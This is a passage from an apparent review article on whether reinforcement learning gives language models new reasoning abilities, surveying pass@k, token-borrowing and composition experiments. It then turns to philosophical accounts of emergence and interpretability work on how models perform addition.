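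Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K problems with a success rate below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. On the AIME, five out of six did. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly impossible.

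Fine-tuning on another model's solutions had a different effect from reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. The small network could evidently gain abilities that reinforcement learning had not produced.

### Borrowing single tokens from the trained model

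In Karan and Du's tests, power sampling, which sharpens a base model without training it, came close to reinforcement learning on competition problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on harder problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, GRPO training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

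Power sampling recovered essentially none of this gain. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 ones. Greedy decoding scored 16.7% and 13.3%, and the trained model scored about 23% on both. A variant that resampled only where the two models were likely to differ scored 9.8% on all 120 problems. These low scores may be partly due to the sampler itself, since 22% of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12% under ordinary sampling.

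The researchers then let the two models write answers together. At each position, both models read the same text so far. If they agreed on the most probable next token, the base model sampled the token as usual. If they disagreed, the trained model's choice went into the answer. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain:

| How the answer was written | Accuracy | Solved within 16 attempts |
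|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The trained model usually starts its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the accuracy gain from training. That figure is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" recovered only 17% and the base model's accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

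Borrowing 4% of the tokens is also a bigger change than it sounds. The jointly written answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so a typical answer contained about 250 borrowed tokens, each of which could affect everything after it. The answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't replace these choices with simple rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed kinds of position cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

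These results count against the simplest version of sharpening, because the base model's preferences were not enough to pick the right tokens. They don't show that the trained model found solutions the base model couldn't reach. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4% of the problems and the base model solved 61.6%. The two together solved 67.5%, which was clearly better than the trained model alone, but the lead over the base model alone fell just short of clear. So the trained model had learned useful choices that its pass@256 score doesn't reflect.

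### Finishing, reliability and reach

Accuracy also depends on whether a model finishes its answer before it runs out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) measured this in 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each with the model its reinforcement learning started from. All the starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Each model answered every physics and mathematics problem eight times, under several token limits.

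Yang divides the change in accuracy into finishing, reliability and reach. If $f$ is the share of answers that a model finishes and $r$ the share of finished answers that are right, then

$$\text{finishing} = (f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})\,r_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{reliability} = f_{\text{old}}\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a model used to finish 60% of its answers and get 70% of those right, and now finishes 90% and gets 72% of those right. Its overall accuracy has risen by 22.8 points, with 21.6 coming from finishing more answers and 1.2 from greater reliability on the answers it finishes.

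Reach is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight answers and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. Yang calculates the other two parts, finishing and reliability, on the remaining problems, so the three add up to the total change in score.

At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the change. A longer limit often removed this advantage. On problems where training had helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens. At the limits under which the developers had trained each model, the average gains on physics were:

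| Models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting model often ran out of tokens | 7.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 16 whose starting model nearly always finished | 0.2 points | 3.2 points |

Reach averaged 0.3 points in these physics tests, and no model gained more than 2.1 points from it on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, but could confirm just five. Of one group of 121, the starting model solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

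The gains in reliability mostly came from steps the starting model could already produce. Language models compared right and wrong answers to find the step that determined whether an answer was right. In one set of 26 such steps, all also appeared in the starting model's other answers. On 17 of the problems, its wrong answers included the step but didn't complete it.

The definition of reach is strict in two ways. It subtracts losses, so a model that gained five problems and lost five similar ones would score about zero. It also leaves out any problem on which the starting model finished none of its eight answers. Counting those problems would raise the reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points.

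Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found the same pattern in a small test of 29 GSM8K problems. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered these problems incorrectly before training but correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. However, 23.5% of its single samples were already correct, so these problems were not far beyond the model's ability before training.

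In another model, with 1.5 billion parameters, Du and colleagues found that a short training run mainly taught the required answer format. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored format in scoring. Training for another 2,000 steps raised that accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which suggests that results from short runs may understate what reinforcement learning can teach.

### Training that reaches unsolved problems

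Cai and colleagues designed a curriculum to deal with groups in which every answer is wrong. They first sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to see how many attempts the model needed. They then chose ten problems that it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it had not solved in 256. After fine-tuning the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, they applied GRPO to a wider range. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

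The experiments used competition mathematics problems and five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training with the curriculum raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases, a base model had failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts. The curriculum turned 226 of those failures into successes, but the trained models failed on 38 problems that their base models had solved.

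This is good evidence that training can extend what a model solves in a realistic number of attempts. But the teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Some of the base models' starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 20% of the MATH500 problems at the first attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Many answers may have been unfinished or in the wrong format, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to finish and format its answers.

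Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that the base model can't reach. Their trained models beat the base models across a wide range of pass@k tests, including on tasks that the base models failed no matter how many attempts they got. They also found that the size of the improvement depended strongly on how good the base model was at the task and how long the training lasted.

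But longer training has limits. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains from ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and the model stopped improving or got worse. In Yang's results, ProRL's successor, ProRL v2, accounted for two of the five physics problems that held up as new after 3,000 training steps, but most of its improvement on physics came from finishing its answers within 8,000 tokens. Across the models Yang studied, the number of training steps hardly predicted reach.

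### Building new procedures from known steps

Inventing a task is a more controlled way to look for new abilities, because researchers then know what the base model has already seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a language with 20 symbols, whose rules replace short strings with single symbols. For example, replacing "dff" with "b", "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a" shortens "dffae" to "bae", then "bc", then "a".

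They trained a small transformer from scratch on chains of single steps, including steps that expand a symbol into a string. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right final symbol. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. To solve those, the model had to combine steps, for instance by going directly from "bae" to "a".

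The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Valid combined steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single steps. Later in training, the model mostly reused combinations it had found earlier.

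The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so false shortcuts could earn it too. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers reinforced these shortcuts, because it copied everything in a successful answer. GRPO also learns from the failures. In a group of $G$ answers with $n$ successes, suppose a habit appears in $k^+$ successful answers and $k^-$ failed ones. The formula for $A_i$ implies that training pushes the habit up or down in proportion to

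$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

A shortcut that appears in two of four successes and three of four failures gets a push of −0.25, so it becomes rarer. Fine-tuning on the successes alone would train the model to copy the shortcut from the two that contain it.

The outcome also depended on pre-training. The model developed combined steps only if its pre-training data contained many string-shortening steps in a row. A control model whose data had the same share of these steps, but fewer in a row, didn't reliably develop combined steps.

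Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, using the task of simplifying logic circuits whose gates had made-up names. They fine-tuned the model to remove one gate at a time. On problems too long for this method, the fine-tuned model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X on seven of nine circuits, although no example had shown this shortcut and no training problem had required it.

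This is the clearest evidence here that rewards alone can build a new procedure, but the result depends heavily on the token limit. The shortcuts were new, though with more tokens the earlier model might have reached the same answers one step at a time. In that case, Yang's method would count some of the improvement as finishing.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also studied combinations. They taught a model a set of functions that transform strings, and then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. For example, one function might reverse a string and another might double its last letter. The model could then solve combinations it hadn't seen, including some with more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training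 on the same data produced none of these results.

Yuan and colleagues write in a separate account of the work that a model rewarded only for applying single functions learned to apply them very well but couldn't combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, its models often scored above 69% on separate skills but had trouble with problems that needed two skills together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

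Rewarding combinations directly works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second required the answer to the first, and then tested models on chains of three:

| Parameters | Trained on single problems | Trained with joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

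In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used RL to train models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models could then handle more numbers than in training and solutions with unfamiliar structures, though some lopsided structures remained difficult. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

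It is less clear whether a model can learn to combine skills from rewards alone. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve problems with three to five chained parts, but only when its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it knew each skill separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One likely reason for the difference is that Yuan's group started from a large pre-trained model, which may already have learned from ordinary text how to combine steps. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reinforce, so a model that never combines the skills correctly gets no signal to learn from.

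### What a finite number of attempts can show

Most of these comparisons count successes in a limited number of samples, so they can miss very rare ones. If a model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. But the true rate could be 0.2% or one in a trillion, so zero successes don't prove that the ability is absent.

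A success at a very large $k$ also proves little, because even random tokens would eventually produce a right answer, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on their base models having succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a reasonable standard for the problems they tested. But it can't settle what happened on a problem where training raised the success rate from one in a million to one in two. The base model could already produce the solution, but 1,000 samples would almost certainly have missed it.

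Yuan and colleagues add that pass@k comparisons are misleading on tasks where the base model already does well. When both the base model and the RL-trained model solve nearly everything in 256 attempts, the gap between them has to shrink.

Yue and colleagues also calculated the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers to two AIME problems, and found it as low as on the base model's own most typical answers. But perplexity is an average over all the tokens, so a few very unlikely ones can have little effect on it. Suppose an answer has 3,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten crucial ones a probability of 0.001 each instead of 0.5. Its perplexity rises by only about 2%, while the chance of producing all ten falls by a factor of about $10^{27}$. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a small share of tokens can account for most of the difference between the base and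 trained models.

Reliability and ability are also hard to separate on long problems, because a small improvement at every step can take a model from almost never solving the whole problem to solving it often. The same improvement would count as greater reliability on a test of single steps and as a new ability on a test of whole solutions.

### Small models and frontier systems

The largest models in these experiments have about 30 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. It is unclear whether the results hold for much larger models with far more training. In Yang's study, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had more reach than any smaller model. Part of this difference came from how strictly the grading program judged the form of an answer, and Yang leaves open whether real reach grows with size.

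Frontier systems can now do things that none of these tests measure. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The models can't have copied the proof from their training data, because nobody had found one. But the proof doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. Outsiders can't test this by giving the base model the same problem and the same number of attempts, because OpenAI keeps the base models of its leading systems private.

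Even that test might not settle the question, because small differences in reliability at each step greatly change the chance of completing a long proof. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 300-step proof about once in five million attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time would succeed in more than a fifth of its attempts. The first model could be able to write every step and still almost never produce the whole proof.

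## Whether a mechanism removes the emergence

Even if researchers could explain every ability in the 2022 catalogue by training, scoring and sampling, people would still disagree about whether those abilities had emerged. Lu and colleagues treat a successful explanation as a reason not to call an ability emergent, and conclude that the abilities they trace mainly to in-context learning are "not truly emergent".

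Physicists and biologists, however, use "emergence" for things they can explain. A flock of birds avoids obstacles as a group because each bird stays close to its neighbours without crowding them and matches their direction. Krakauer and colleagues list flocking as an example of emergence, with these rules as its mechanism. On this view, a mechanism makes an ability less surprising, but whether the ability is emergent depends on its other properties.

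### When the only way to know is to run the system

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a definition of emergence that allows for mechanisms. In a system of small parts that change according to a rule, a large-scale state is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulating the changes step by step.

Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and settles down after 1,103 steps. The only known way to find that out is to run the game. Another five-cell pattern, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. After a million steps on an empty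 grid, it will have moved 250,000 cells. We can work that out without a simulation, so the glider's position is not weakly emergent.

Under the definition, the plateau and sudden drop in the model with two weights that multiply are not weakly emergent, because a formula gives the product of the weights at any time. Nobody has such a formula for addition in a large language model, and the only known way to find out how that ability develops is to train the model.

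A good forecast would count against emergence as Wei and colleagues define it, because their definition requires unpredictability, but not against weak emergence. Hu and colleagues predicted the programming score of their largest model almost exactly, but they did it by extrapolating from smaller models they had trained. Bedau discusses a similar case. One can run many random grids, measure how often they produce gliders, and state a law about it, but gliders remain weakly emergent.

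Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino's fate requires simulation, and relies on the lack of any known shortcut. Claims about language models rest on the same kind of evidence, so a better theory of training could overturn them. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* mentions Wilson's objection that the definition describes only what people can know. Bedau answers that a shorter derivation either exists or doesn't, and that without one, even an unlimited calculator would have to simulate.

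He also accepts that weak emergence is very common, and that a knife's ability to slice bread may qualify. If most complicated systems have weakly emergent states, we learn little about addition in particular by calling it weakly emergent.

### Havlík's argument

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) draws on Bedau to argue that the debates over metrics, loss and in-context learning miss the point. Abilities such as recognising a cat or holding a conversation belong to the whole network rather than to any single neuron, and Havlík argues that nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of its neurons. He also points to networks' extreme sensitivity to small changes, citing a finding that altering one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can affect training as much as choosing all the weights afresh. He concludes that the abilities "must be emergent".

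A smoother metric therefore cannot remove the emergence, because the model has the ability however people graph its performance. Havlík replies differently to Lu and colleagues, arguing that inside the network, solved examples and the question are all just patterns of activity, and nothing marks some of them as examples. He therefore sees no reason to credit the ability to the examples rather than to the network.

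This reply doesn't answer Lu and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can remove the examples from a prompt and measure the change in accuracy, whether or not the neurons distinguish the examples from the rest of the text. If accuracy falls to chance, the examples made a difference.

The larger difficulty is that no result from a language model seems to count against Havlík's conclusion. An ability can appear suddenly or gradually, with or without examples, and still belong to the whole network. Reciting a memorised table of sums would also qualify as emergent, because no single neuron contains the table, and so would always giving the same wrong answer. Calling an ability emergent in this sense therefore doesn't distinguish a method of adding from memorised answers.

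In *Emergence Made Ontological?*, Huneman (2008) made this objection to all definitions based on wholes and parts, saying that they make many ordinary properties emergent. A pocket calculator, for instance, can add although none of its transistors can. To exclude the calculator, Havlík needs his further claim that a network's abilities cannot be deduced from its parts. That claim could be false, but he treats it as true in principle and regards mechanistic explanation as an unsatisfactory goal. Huneman's solution, which is close to Bedau's, is to define a property as emergent when there is no shortcut through the simulation.

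### A simpler description inside the model

Krakauer and colleagues set a test that a model can fail. They require a simpler internal description that predicts the behaviour without the details of the weights and activations. Engineers can predict how water flows from bulk properties such as mass and pressure, for example, without tracking its molecules. The change need not be abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues say that the term typically applies when at least some of these conditions hold:

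- Scaling: adding more components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, and a new description fits it afterwards.
- Compression: the model makes use of compressed internal representations.
- Novel bases: the model finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- Generalisation: what the model learned for one task helps it with different ones.

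They also count compression among the ordinary processes that adequately describe most so-called emergence in language models, so it appears on both sides of their argument. If researchers found that a model had replaced thousands of memorised sums with one short method, a sceptic could call this ordinary compression. Someone else could call it a compressed representation that the model uses, which is one of the five conditions.

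The wording of the condition excludes a model that merely gives text a short code, because the model must also work with a compressed representation internally. But a method of addition that a model learned by predicting text would fit both descriptions.

The same finding could also count for emergence on one definition and against it on another. Suppose researchers derived a simple description of a model's arithmetic from its weights, and could then predict its answers, including its mistakes, without running it. This would be Krakauer and colleagues' strongest evidence for emergence. By Bedau's definition, the answers would no longer be weakly emergent, because the description would be a shortcut to predicting them.

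Krakauer and colleagues warn that they would hardly call a trained system's property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it, because training adjusts every parameter individually to fit a large body of human knowledge. They don't say how much training counts as programming, so it is unclear how this warning applies to GPT-3, which learned addition even though its developers didn't set out to teach it.

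### What researchers have found inside models that add

Berti and colleagues turn this criterion into three questions: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on that circuit changes the behaviour, and whether someone who knows the circuit can predict the behaviour without knowing the individual weights. Addition is one of the few abilities with evidence on all three.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of new sums right by combining an estimate of the answer's size with information about its remainders. For 15 + 93, some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108, and others raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder as 108 after division by 2, 5 or 10. If the estimate leaves only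 the numbers from 104 to 112, and the remainder after division by 10 is 8, the answer has to be 108.

Zhou and colleagues filtered out size information and remainder information separately and found that the model needed both. The feed-forward layers mainly estimated the size, and the attention layers mainly worked out the remainders. Removing size information from the attention layers, or remainder information from the feed-forward layers, did no harm.

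A mechanism like this can also serve other tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has separate representations for months, weekdays and hours but reuses its ordinary base-10 addition for all of them. This is evidence for generalisation as well as for a new internal alphabet.

Some of the evidence for such an alphabet is weaker than it looks. In many models, the representations of numbers contain a pattern that repeats every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that the same pattern appears without any model, in how often each number occurs in text. The pattern was stronger in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, than in a transformer, but a simple classifier could not separate odd numbers from even ones using the LSTM's representations.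 The filtering experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's answers.

The evidence is thinner on Berti and colleagues' third question, whether the answers can be predicted without the weights. Baeumel and colleagues could control a single digit of an answer by intervening on the neurons for its position, but this doesn't show that anyone could predict the answer without the weights. For 15 + 93, Zhou and colleagues found that five repeating patterns in the model's final scores were enough to pick out 108, but they had to run the model to get those patterns. Addition therefore does well on the first two questions but only partly meets the requirement of the third.

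### Addition under the four mechanisms

None of this explains how a model came to add, or why the scores jumped. Gradient learning is most relevant to when addition appears in training. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learned the digits of a sum from the most significant to the least, the reverse of the order in which people learn to calculate them. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) also found that a small model learned each digit separately, and that it learned to use a carried 1 later than it learned to add the digits themselves.

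Scoring explains how such progress looks from outside. Suppose a model learns a three-digit answer one digit at a time, and guesses each digit it has not yet learned with a 10% chance of being right:

| Digits learned | Digits right on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| Hundreds | 40% | 1% |
| Hundreds and tens | 70% | 10% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

The digits improve in equal steps, but almost all of the gain in correct whole answers comes with the last digit. GPT-3's three largest models scored 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% on three-digit addition, much like the last three rows. This may be a coincidence, and checking it would require GPT-3's accuracy on each digit, which those scores don't include. But it shows how the two mechanisms could combine. Gradient learning would produce the steps, and exact-match scoring would make the last one look like the whole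 ability.

Compression is meant to explain why a model that can add also gets new sums right. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter networks only on sums. With numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits, the networks reliably learned representations that encoded the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer was a single token, there were only about 500,000 different sums, and the networks saw each one about 1,000 times. Of two runs with the same training method but different seeds, one eventually generalised and the other never did.

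A table of those 500,000 answers takes about 5 million bits. That is about 0.5% of what such a network could store at 3.6 bits per parameter, so it could have memorised them without finding a rule. All the nine-digit sums would have been too many to memorise. Fu and colleagues instead emphasise that splitting an answer into tokens makes each token a remainder after division by 1,000, so the network has to learn remainders. Both explanations fit the difference between the two tasks.

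The general method may still have limits. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that a model needed more and more examples to learn each additional digit when sums were written in the usual way. In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), small models extended a three-digit method to longer numbers after training on a tiny set of longer sums.

Earlier training also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained from scratch on addition learned only to estimate the size of the answer, and was less accurate than the pre-trained model. Giving a new network the number representations from a pre-trained model raised its accuracy on test sums to 100%. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the pre-training text with a randomly drawn one, and the resulting model learned six- and nine-digit addition much more slowly during fine-tuning. In ordinary pre-training,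 the useful number representations had formed smoothly, so gradual change in one stage of training can prepare a model for faster change in a later stage.

### Where the explanations compete

The explanations have different implications for GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter model, which got 0.9% of three-digit sums right. If the cause was slow gradient learning, more training on the same text should have taught the model to add. If the cause was limited capacity, more training should have made little difference, but the model should have done better if sums had appeared more often in the text. If scoring hid the model's ability, it should already have given the correct digits a much higher probability than chance. Post-training cannot be the reason, because none of the GPT-3 models in that test had any.

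To separate these explanations, researchers could train models of several sizes from scratch, with at least ten random seeds for each size, on text in which they had counted the sums. They would save frequent checkpoints and change one thing at a time:

| Change | Explanation under test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the probability of each digit | Scoring | The jump between sizes disappears in every seed |
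| Train the smaller models for longer | Gradient learning | They learn to add, but later |
| Make sums more common in the text | Limited capacity | Models that longer training did not help now learn to add |
| Randomise the numbers in the early text | Staged training | Models learn to add later or not at all |

Making sums more frequent would also speed up gradient learning, so this change is informative only for models that longer training had failed to help. Randomising the early numbers might only lengthen the plateau before addition appears. If so, staged training and gradient learning would be parts of the same explanation.

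Zhao and colleagues found that their addition networks still split into two groups under a continuous measure, which is evidence against scoring as a complete explanation. However, they tested the networks on longer numbers than those in training, which is a harder test than GPT-3's.

### How many of the 137 abilities have a known mechanism

Few abilities have received as much attention as addition. Berti and colleagues write that interpretability research is beginning to provide evidence of internal mechanisms for "a handful of abilities" and that most of the 137 remain untested, but they give no exact count.

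One example is work by Yang and colleagues on abstract patterns, such as telling ABA from ABB. In models from three families, early attention heads turned tokens into abstract symbols, later heads continued the pattern of symbols, and other heads turned the result back into a token. Four GPT-2 models lacked robust versions of the early heads and did poorly on the task.

The list itself makes an exact count difficult. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* includes 67 BIG-bench tasks and 51 subjects from the MMLU exam, such as marketing and virology. Each subject probably doesn't have its own mechanism, since many questions probably depend on the same skills in reading, recall and multiple choice. Another seven entries are individual tasks, including addition and subtraction, and the other 12 are prompting and training strategies. One of these strategies is taking a majority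 vote over several answers, which happens outside the model, so it would make no sense to look for a circuit that does it.
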